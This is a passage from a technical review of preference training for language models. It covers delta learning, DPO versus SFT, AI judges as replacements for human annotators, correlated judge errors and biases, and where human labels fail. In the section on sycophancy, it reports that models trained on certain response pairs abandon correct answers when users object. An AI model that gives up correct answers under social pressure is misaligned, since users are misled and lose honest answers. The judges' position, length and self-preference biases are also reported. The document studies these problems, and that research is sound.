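| Best | High | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |

Improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while changing the rejected response from "high" to "worst" added only 2.9. On the other four benchmarks, the two changes had similar effects, 2.9 and 2.2 points respectively. The full table is therefore weaker evidence than the AlpacaEval 2 column alone that the quality of the chosen response matters more than that of the rejected one.

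Replacing a low-scoring chosen response with the best one also widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects, and these provide their strongest evidence. With the gap held at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, better chosen responses added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and about 3 points each on IFEval and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With the chosen responses kept the same, widening the gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and less than 1 point on each of the other two.

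### Improving a model with weaker responses

Geng and colleagues first found a result that seems to contradict this. They removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. The average score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.9 to 56.1 with SFT on the remaining chosen responses, but rose to 64.5 with DPO on the same responses, each paired with a worse one.

An experiment designed to isolate the cause measured quality only by the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 headings per response before training.

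| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the examples, but DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the two responses and far beyond both, until nearly every word was a heading. This result conflicts with another theorem by Pan and colleagues, under which DPO can't change the probability of a good response that is missing from the data. The theorem would hold if each response had its own parameter. In a language model all responses share parameters, so training on one changes the probability of others.

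Geng and colleagues then rebuilt Tülu 3's preference data without strong models. The original pairs contained responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o had judged them at a cost of about $10,000. For the new pairs, they used the same 271,000 prompts but no judge. A small model wrote every chosen response, and an even smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one.

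| Preference data | IFEval | MATH | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 71.3 | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 72.5 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.0 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 78.6 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 80.4 | 42.6 | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original, but its chosen responses, which came from Qwen 2.5 3B, were weak only on average. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on MATH, twice the trained model's score, so the gain there could come from imitating a stronger model. The IFEval result is more convincing because responses from Qwen 2.5 3B, which scores only 64.0 there, helped raise the trained model from 71.3 to 78.6.

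The DPO solution derived by Pan and colleagues helps explain this. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, while the chosen responses are correct 60% of the time and the rejected ones 40%. SFT on the chosen responses would lower the model's accuracy towards 60%. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO solution would instead raise it to 90%. Correct answers are 1.5 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and wrong answers are 1.5 times as common among the rejected responses as among the chosen ones, so the solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, from 4 to 1 up to 9 to 1. Smaller values of $\beta$ would raise accuracy further.

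Geng and colleagues proved a related result for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. A student is trained to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a weaker one. The strength $\alpha$ of each classifier measures how closely its parameters point in the right direction, with 1 being perfect. The useful part of the training signal is

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the strengths of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The student improves if this exceeds a noise term, which is large when the difference between the teachers' errors resembles the student's own errors. With teachers at 0.4 and 0.3 (63% and 60% accuracy) and a student at 0.6 (70%), the useful part is 0.064. For a student at 0.95 (90%), it is only 0.010, so much less noise is enough to cancel it.

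In a model with many parameters, unrelated errors rarely point in similar directions, so the noise term is usually small. This argument holds only if the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, which may not be true of language models trained on similar text.

### How large the difference needs to be

Geng and colleagues also trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. GPT-4o scored the models' responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average difference in score up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. It also stopped improving much once the model writing the chosen responses was about as strong as the one being trained.

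The model got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of the 32-billion or 14-billion one. In both cases, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, multiplied by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this scaled difference is 1 whether the chosen response's log-probability rises by 5 and the rejected one's falls by 5, or they fall by 20 and 30. When both responses are much better than what the model writes, lowering both may suppress good behaviour.

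### Olmo 3's preference data

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute used delta learning in its next open model family. For the Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, Qwen 3 32B generated the chosen responses and Qwen 3 0.6B the rejected ones. The team had used an AI judge for its earlier models, but that method needs responses from many different models, and few open models at the time wrote out their reasoning. The team filtered only the chosen responses, because a wrong answer among the rejected ones might provide a useful contrast.

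For the Instruct models, which answer directly, the team combined two kinds of pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The same two Qwen models produced 125,000 pairs with reasoning switched off. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. A further 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations.

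Ettinger and colleagues report that the two kinds of pairs brought complementary gains, and that preference training improved reasoning beyond what SFT alone could achieve. More pairs weren't always better, and stopping early was important, so the team tuned the amount of preference data along with the learning rate.

Olmo 3 shows that delta learning works in a full training pipeline, but it is a weak test of the claim that a model can learn from pairs whose chosen responses are poor. Its chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B, which is much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, so they were good as well as much better than the rejected ones.

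### What else differs between two models

The examples so far treat the two responses in a pair as differing in quality. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested how much of that difference is correctness. The researchers built a set of pairs for each combination of right and wrong answers, using a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model's responses to the same 3,500 mathematics problems, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set. The model scored about 71.1% before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Pairs with two wrong answers helped, and so did pairs in which the wrong answer was chosen over the right one, so at least part of the gain must come from something other than preferring correct answers.

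One possibility is style. A larger model may use more bullet points than a smaller one, and if it writes every chosen response, the model in training can tell the responses apart by their bullet points. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how reliable such a shortcut is. If a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and a share $p_r$ of rejected ones, someone who looked only at that feature would identify the chosen response with accuracy

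$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left|p_c - p_r\right|$$

Suppose one model writes the chosen responses and uses bullet points in 80% of them, while another writes the rejected responses and uses them in 20%. Checking only for bullet points would then predict whether a response was chosen with 80% accuracy, and more data from the same two models wouldn't reduce this. If many models write the responses, and each model's are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, their habits partly cancel out.

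In their data, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen 3 4B and 0.6B, compared with 55% in a dataset that a judge labelled. Two OLMo pairings had almost no difference in length. But for school mathematics problems, a simple classifier could often distinguish chosen from rejected responses by their formatting alone, and for one pairing it did so perfectly.

Curci and colleagues then trained several chat models on the same prompts with different responses. The table gives the change in the average of seven benchmarks, in percentage points:

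| Model trained | Many models, with a judge | Two models, average of five pairings | Nine models, without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Response pairs from only two models were less useful, and adding more models recovered part of the loss in three of the four cases. Models trained on the two-model data learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more easily, but their benchmark scores improved less, as one would expect if they had learned shortcuts.

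The evidence for shortcuts is indirect, because Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic differences and train again. To build the nine-model dataset, they also ranked the models by their scores on three benchmarks from the final evaluation, including IFEval, where the gains were largest. Choosing responses from models that follow instructions well could explain some of that improvement without any change in shortcuts.

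These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues on a similar model. Using pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, they raised the average score of OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly more than the original judged data did. For OLMo 2 1B, Curci and colleagues found that judged data added 4.80 points, while two-model pairs lowered the score by 0.14. Neither team tested the other's combination of models, so the size of the trained model and the choice of the two generating models could each explain the difference.

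*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure. Qwen 3 8B scored 1.3 points lower on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, after training on pairs from the 7- and 3-billion-parameter versions of ZeroSearch, a model trained to use a search engine. The researchers suspect that the two versions had trained on tasks of different difficulty and learned different skills, so the larger one wasn't simply a better version of the smaller one.

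### When the two positions are compatible

Both positions can be right if the chosen responses differ in quality relative to the model being trained. When the chosen responses are much better than the model's own, SFT on them brings most of the gain and the rejected responses add little, as Pan and colleagues found. When the chosen responses are no better than the model's own, SFT doesn't help, and the model can learn only from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

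Both sets of experiments show that the two responses in a pair need to differ somewhat in quality, and that widening the gap eventually adds little. Even Pan and colleagues' results offer some support for delta learning. Their weakest pairs, which ranked a "low" response over a "worst" one, raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 25.8, more than half the improvement from the best pairs.

Geng and colleagues found little further benefit from improving chosen responses beyond the model's own level, while Pan and colleagues found a large one. The choice of benchmark doesn't fully explain this difference. In the Tülu 3 experiment, GPT-4o rated the chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B lower than the original ones (3.98 versus 4.44 out of 5), but the model trained on them did better on AlpacaEval 2 (36.1 versus 32.8). Another possible reason is that Pan and colleagues used a reward model to select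 the best response to each prompt, whereas Geng and colleagues used all the responses from a single model. Reward-model selection may favour qualities that score well on AlpacaEval.

### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

Two models can also differ in behaviour that appears in none of the training pairs. Blank and colleagues studied one such behaviour, sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Their training pairs involved no human rankings, which can also encourage sycophancy.

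Researchers asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. They then challenged each answer with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagreed. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model changed its correct answer in 12.5% of cases after SFT and in 31.6% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same, at 33.0%, after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

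To find the source, Blank and colleagues repeated the training from the SFT model with different data:

| Training after SFT | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on pairs chosen by the GPT judge | 21.1% |
| DPO on Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B | 38.1% |
| DPO on Qwen 3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen responses in the full DPO dataset | 21.3% |

Most of the increase came from the delta learning pairs. Qwen 3 32B gave up 13.6% of its correct answers, over 20 times the rate of Qwen 3 0.6B (0.6%). The trained model gave in far more often than either, much as the model in the headings experiment used far more headings than its examples. Across 15 pairings, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

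The pairs looked harmless. Only 4% contained more than one exchange, and a user corrected a fact in just 11. When exactly one response in a pair accepted a user's false claim, that response was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so a careful reader would have expected these pairs to reduce sycophancy, if anything.

Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Removing the 60,000 pairs a detection method flagged as most suspicious didn't reduce sycophancy. Training on a random 75,000 of the delta learning pairs was enough to bring the sycophancy rate to 31.1%, the level of the finished DPO model. This is probably because DPO makes the model generally more like Qwen 3 32B and less like Qwen 3 0.6B, even in situations the training prompts don't cover.

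The same thing happened to Tülu 3. Its original DPO stage, which used judged pairs from many models, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%. They recommend pairing chosen and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy, which a judge and a large pool of models can help achieve.

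The increase in Olmo 3 appeared only when users objected without suggesting another answer. When the user named a wrong option, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and the DPO model 96.7%. The test also included only questions the models had first answered correctly, so it can't distinguish sycophancy from a general willingness to reconsider, which would be useful after a wrong answer.

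### On-policy and borrowed responses

Responses written by other models can be better than on-policy responses, which the model in training writes itself, but they may fit that model less well. For example, the rejected response in a pair might claim that fish make the sea salty. If the model wouldn't make that claim, training it to reject the response won't correct a mistake it makes.

Pan and colleagues tested this by mixing on-policy rejected responses into their UltraFeedback pairs:

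| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| High quality | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| High quality | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Low quality | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Low quality | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Low quality | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

Including a small share of on-policy responses improved performance in chat and mathematics, especially when the chosen responses were good, but doubling that share brought no further improvement. Pan and colleagues kept the share low because earlier work had found that using a lot of on-policy data can make training unstable.

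On-policy responses can also serve as the chosen ones. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of Llama 3.2 3B, so it never saw a chosen response better than its own. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same responses lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain is only slightly larger than the 0.3-point change in Tülu 3's average when only the random seed changed. But reversing the pairs lowered the score to 63.2, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

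Training a model on responses similar to its own doesn't guarantee good results. Two of the pairings that Curci and colleagues tested on OLMo 2 1B used rejected responses from the finished version of that model, which should be similar to what OLMo 2 1B itself writes. Both lowered its average score, by 0.44 and 0.88 points, while two pairings of Qwen models raised it slightly.

### Choosing the rejected response by score

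A developer who draws several responses from one model and scores them also has to decide which one to reject. The obvious candidate is the worst. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gaps, in standard deviations, are:

| Responses drawn | Best response, above average | Gap to the worst | Gap to a random other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.06 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.85 | 1.63 |
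| 30 | 2.04 | 4.09 | 2.11 |

Sampling more responses improves the chosen one, regardless of which response the developer rejects. Pan and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Khaki and colleagues in which rejecting a random response worked about as well as rejecting the worst one. This fits the evidence that widening the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses stops helping once the gap is large enough.

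Some researchers found that moderate gaps in quality between the chosen and rejected responses work better than the largest ones. The lowest-scoring of 30 responses may be a rare failure, such as an answer that breaks off halfway, and rejecting it would correct few of the model's usual mistakes. In experiments by Pan and colleagues on UltraFeedback, however, rejecting the worst response worked best. There were only five responses per prompt, so the worst may not have been so unusual.

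Drawing both responses from the same model also avoids one of the problems with two-model pairs, where formatting can reveal which model wrote each response. Responses from the same model have the same habits of style before selection, but a scorer that favours long answers would still make the chosen ones longer on average.

### The same pair can help one model and harm another

Zhang and colleagues found, in the work on data filtering described earlier, that pairs useful to one model could harm another. The experiments by Curci and colleagues show the same for whole datasets. Each row below uses the same prompts and responses, and the numbers are changes in the seven-benchmark average:

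| Chosen over rejected | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2 1.5B | Qwen 1.5 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B over 0.6B | +1.64 | +0.15 | −1.02 | −0.71 |
| Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B | +0.32 | +0.17 | +0.18 | −0.14 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | +0.98 | +1.32 | +0.98 | +0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | +0.57 | +0.78 | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | +0.57 | +0.33 | +0.36 | +0.80 |

Differences of a few tenths could be due to chance, but the first row ranges from a clear gain to a clear loss. The pairing that helped Gemma 2 2B most was the worst of the five for Qwen 1.5 4B and Mistral 7B.

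The most useful pairs differ between models, partly because a DPO update is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The same pair can therefore change two models by different amounts. The quality of the responses relative to the model's own also matters. A set of responses of which 60% are correct provides good examples for a model that is right 40% of the time, but bad ones for a model that is right 80% of the time. Paired with suitable rejected responses, the same set could help both models.

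How much a model gains from a difference between two responses also depends on what it can do before training. A model that already explains evaporation in every answer about the sea gains nothing from training that favors such answers. Geng and colleagues leave open which properties of the difference matter besides its size, so developers still have to train a model on a sample of pairs to find out whether the remaining pairs are worth using.

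## AI judges as a replacement for human annotators

An AI judge is a language model prompted to score or rank responses in place of a person. AI judges labelled much of the preference data described so far, including most of Tülu 3's. They cost far less than human annotators, so developers have good reason to use them if their labels are as useful.

### How Tülu 3 turned ratings into pairs

Lambert and colleagues adapted a procedure Cui and colleagues developed in 2023 for the UltraFeedback dataset. They began with the mixture of used and unused prompts described earlier and added constraints to some. For each prompt, they randomly drew four models from a pool of open and proprietary ones, and each wrote one response. In part of the data, one response came from Tülu 3's own SFT model.

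GPT-4o then rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The team averaged the four ratings, marked the response with the highest average as chosen, and picked the rejected response at random from those with lower averages.

The ratings below are invented to show the procedure on the earlier prompt, which asked for three sentences explaining to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty:

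| Response | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, three sentences | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B: five sentences, salt comes from fish | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.75 |
| C: correct, but eight sentences | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.50 |
| D: three clear sentences, one false claim | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.75 |

Response A becomes the chosen response, and B, C and D each have a one-in-three chance of being the rejected one. Truthfulness makes up only a quarter of the average, so D ranks above C even though D contains a false claim. If A had not been in the draw, D would have been the chosen response.

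High ratings also don't guarantee that a response follows the prompt. Lambert and colleagues generated over 66,000 pairs from prompts with constraints that a program could check, and only about 26,000 of the responses GPT-4o chose met them. GPT-4o may often have had no response to choose from that met every constraint. Adding only the verified pairs raised the IFEval score by 1 point and slightly lowered the overall average, so the team used the unverified version in its final mixture.

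### Human and AI labels on the same items

Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, measured agreement on 300 pairs of Chinese responses. Three doctoral students and six AI judges labelled the same pairs. These averages come from their published agreement scores:

| Annotators compared | Average agreement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 78.4% | 76.7–80.0% |
| A person and an AI judge | 82.9% | 74.3–90.3% |
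| Two AI judges | 92.7% | 89.6–96.0% |

On average, the human annotators agreed more with the AI judges than with each other. Jin and colleagues concluded that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. But the annotators were all students working in computer science, and the prompts covered 724 university subjects, so some of their disagreement may have come from unfamiliar material. They could also declare a tie, which gave them another way to disagree.

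Agreement depends heavily on which pairs the annotators compare. Jin and colleagues drew responses from models ranging from 0.5 to 236 billion parameters, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources. Two judges agreed on 74.0% of pairs on average, and a judge matched the datasets' own labels on only 66.5% of held-out pairs. Some of those labels came from people and others from AI judges or benchmark answers, so the 66.5% figure only partly measures agreement with human judgement.

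People and AI judges can also differ in how readily they declare a winner. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people and AI judges compared responses from a model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version produced which response. By majority vote, the AI judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%. People preferred the trained model in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%, with ties in the remaining 40%. Excluding ties, the trained model won 83% of the AI verdicts and 85% of the human ones. The two groups agreed on the overall result, but a dataset labelled by the AI judges would contain many preferences where people saw no difference.

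### Models trained on each kind of label

Agreement with people matters less to a developer than the quality of the model that the labels produce. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on differently labelled versions of two public datasets, HH-RLHF and the TL;DR summaries. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's responses to those of the SFT model:

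| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels corrected by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% "human" labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% "human" labels on targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The original human labels were hardly better than GPT-4o's. With 4,000 test prompts per dataset, chance could produce a difference of about 2 points, so neither gap is clear evidence that the human labels were better. On HH-RLHF, neither set of labels produced a model clearly better than the SFT model it started from.

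To make the corrected version, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The improvement suggests that a model trained on human labels can average out some of the annotators' random mistakes.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports a similar effect with a much smaller annotator. A 125-million-parameter model learned from part of HH-RLHF, then labelled pairs for a model ten times its size. On a test based on a separate reward model, the larger model scored 65.9% when trained on these labels and 64.4% when trained on human labels. Training on only the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident raised the score to 67.7%.

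The choice of AI judge seems to matter little. Lambert and colleagues had five judges label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The models' average scores across twelve benchmarks ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o, and some of that spread may be due to chance. The experiment included no human labels, so it shows only that these judges were about equally useful, which would also be true if they made the same mistakes.

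### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

The last row of the table shows Xu and colleagues' method, in which people label only the pairs that the AI judge probably got wrong. GPT-4o first labels every pair, using a description of the task and a list of criteria. A reward model trained on these labels then scores both responses in each pair. If the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If the scores are close or the rejected response scores higher, the pair is either hard or mislabelled.

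At the bottom of this ranking, where the reward model strongly prefers the rejected response, the method reverses the labels automatically. Human annotators label the pairs just above these. The next reward model trains on the pairs whose labels seem most reliable and on four copies of each human-labelled pair, but not on the uncertain pairs in between. After several rounds on a quarter of the dataset, the final reward model labels the full dataset.

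GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate on HH-RLHF. With human labels for 6% of the dataset, the reward model reached 89.6%. Relabeling a random 6% instead would correct only about 1.5% of the dataset, because about three-quarters of GPT-4o's labels are already right. The human labels were also necessary. In a test that began with labels from GPT-4o mini, accuracy was about 75% after five rounds without human help and 87.7% after five rounds with it.

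These results probably overstate how well the method would work with real annotators, because nobody labelled anything new for the experiment. The "human" answers were the corrected labels, all of which agreed with a reward model. A method that uses reward models to find errors should do well when another reward model determines what counts as an error. Real annotators would also make mistakes, especially on the hard pairs the method sends them.

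Skywork's project, described earlier, used new human labels in a similar way, and Liu and colleagues included up to eight labelled examples in the instructions for their AI judges. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains models to handle private information appropriately, two to six people annotate two reference responses to every training prompt. The AI judge receives these annotations when it scores a new response to the same prompt.

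### Why agreement does not establish correctness

If the AI judges in the study by Jin and colleagues made mistakes independently, their 92.7% agreement would imply that each is right about 96% of the time, by the same calculation as for human annotators. But AI judges, like people, can also agree because they share a mistake, so high agreement isn't necessarily strong evidence that they are right.

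Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes by comparing their choices with trusted labels. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, they calculate an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

Ten judges count as ten if their errors are unrelated ($\bar\rho = 0$) and as one if they always make the same errors ($\bar\rho = 1$). Hossain and colleagues used five open models with two prompt styles each and found a correlation of 0.21, so their ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

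Stronger AI judges made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each 91 to 93% accurate on 400 RewardBench pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so using all three was equivalent to using only 1.4 independent judges.

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.6% of pairs, and fewer than 1% of the labels they agreed on would be wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on nearly 5% of pairs, and keeping only the labels they agree on reduces the error rate from 8% to about 5%.

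A majority vote of the three strong judges was 93.3% accurate on RewardBench, barely better than a single judge. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, the vote was 68.0% accurate, below the judges' individual average of 71%. Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent information, because their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. A mixed group of eleven judges was the most accurate on the safety data, at 71.3%, but slightly less accurate than the three strong judges on RewardBench.

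Shared errors can also make the difference between two models look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench and had the ten open judges vote on them. A statistical test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, compared with only 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

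AI judges can be wrong fairly often even when they all agree. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three AI judges compared grammar corrections, and four people checked 100 of the pairs. Where the people reached a consensus, unanimous AI labels matched it in 77.4% of cases and split votes in 57.9%. Keeping only unanimous labels therefore seems to help, although the percentages imply that the two groups contained only about 31 and 19 pairs. The people also preferred rewritten sentences more often than the judges did (83.3% of the relevant pairs, compared with 66.7%), a difference that agreement among the judges could not have revealed.

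*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that AI judges from different companies agreed with each other more than with the human labels when grading against written criteria. Possible reasons include similar training, overly literal reading of the criteria and a tendency to avoid top grades.

### Position, length and self-preference

AI judges can favour a response because of where it appears. Cao and colleagues tested 21 judges and excluded two from one analysis because their position bias was so severe when comparing responses on single qualities, such as clarity. Including these two lowered agreement on the qualities from 85.9% to 83.6% among judges that had chosen different winners.

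The usual correction for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and average the scores, as Jin and colleagues did. Suppose a judge adds half a point to whichever response it reads first, and that A deserves 4.0 and B 3.8. If B comes first, it wins by 4.3 to 4.0. Averaged over both orders, A wins by 4.25 to 4.05. Using both orders doubles the number of comparisons, and it doesn't correct a bias towards long answers, because swapping the responses doesn't change their length.

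Length bias is harder to define, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred responses tended to be wordier in the Nectar dataset but less wordy in PPE Best-of-K. In the judge-labelled data from Curci and colleagues, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs, which suggests at most a mild preference for length.

Developers can reduce the effect of response length during judging or training. Xu and colleagues told their judge to prefer concise answers. Lambert and colleagues instead modified the DPO loss so that each response's change in log-probability is divided by its number of tokens. This prevents a long response from dominating the loss just because it has more tokens to adjust.

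A judge may also favour text written by its own model, which can bias the training labels towards that model's habits. To avoid this kind of bias, Xu and colleagues used Claude to evaluate their finished models, since GPT models had supplied the training labels. The risk was greater for Jin and colleagues, because GPT-4 wrote one of the five responses to each prompt and alone provided the final labels. In their agreement test, however, GPT-4 disagreed with the other judges on only 6.6% of pairs on average. If the tested pairs were representative, the other judges must have shared any large preference GPT-4 had for its own answers.

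Even a judge with none of these biases has to decide which qualities matter most. Cao and colleagues asked each judge to compare responses on 87 separate qualities and then estimated how much each one affected the judge's overall choice. Judges that chose different winners still agreed on most individual qualities, but they weighted them differently. For example, one Gemma model gave empathy more weight than correctness. Agreement was much lower on some of the most important qualities, such as factual accuracy, at 64.2%.

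Average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0% when the judges' answers on the 87 qualities stayed the same but the weights on those answers were refitted to each dataset's labels. In a smaller test of four judges, fitting the weights to only 256 labels per dataset raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the judge. Tülu 3's equal weighting of four aspects may therefore poorly match what a particular group of users wants, and a few hundred human labels could help correct the weights.

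### What the labels cost

The AI judgements behind Tülu 3's preference data cost roughly 4 cents per pair, based on the total that Geng and colleagues reported. For a simpler task, identifying hate speech on TikTok, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) puts human annotation at $100 to $400 and AI annotation at less than $10 for small sets and $10 to $100 for large ones. Classifiers trained on 25,000 AI labels outperformed those trained on all the human labels for three of the four base models tested. Comparing two long answers takes a person longer than classifying a short text, so the difference in cost is probably larger for preference pairs.

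### The case for keeping people involved

Whether AI judges can replace annotators depends partly on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) names three possible roles: extension, evidence and authority. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for training on human rankings.) If annotators only extend the developer's judgement to more examples, an AI judge that applies the same guidelines equally well can replace them.

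If annotators provide evidence of what users want, someone still has to check the AI judge's predictions against real users. Replacing annotators is hardest to justify if they have some authority over how a model should behave on contested questions, because they would not have made the choice themselves even if the judge predicted it correctly.

One argument for AI judges is that human annotation often relies on a single person, who may represent the users poorly. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) tested how well language models and human annotators estimate the views of a group, such as women. The models' estimates had much lower error, and their advantage was greatest when only one person's answer was available.

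Suppose 60% of a group prefers response A. One person's answer, counted as 0% or 100%, has an average squared error of 0.24 as an estimate of that share. A model that always estimates 40% has a squared error of 0.04, even though it gets the majority wrong. Averaging six people's answers gives the same expected error as the model. Adding more people reduces that error further, but the model's error stays the same however often the developer queries it.

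Using many different models raises this limit only slightly. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the votes of 32 models with the spread of human answers on three tasks about whether one sentence follows from or explains another. The panel estimated that spread about as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. This suggests that a panel of AI judges can be a better guide to a group's views than one annotator but a worse one than five, though the tasks did not involve preference rankings.

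## Where human judgement fails on hard or subtle tasks

Measuring AI judges against people assumes the people's labels are worth matching. On hard or subtle tasks, human labels can fail for four reasons. The table illustrates them with the question of why the sea is salty, this time with no instruction about length or audience.

| Why the label is unreliable | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
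| The responses are nearly equal | Both explain rivers and evaporation correctly | Allow ties, discard the pair or find harder prompts |
| Annotators want different things | One response is a sentence long, the other a page | Specify the task or keep every annotator's label |
| The annotator cannot check the answer | The responses give different figures for the salt that rivers carry | Provide time, search tools, specialists or an automatic check |
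| Style sways the annotator | The wrong response is confident and praises the question | Judge accuracy separately from style |

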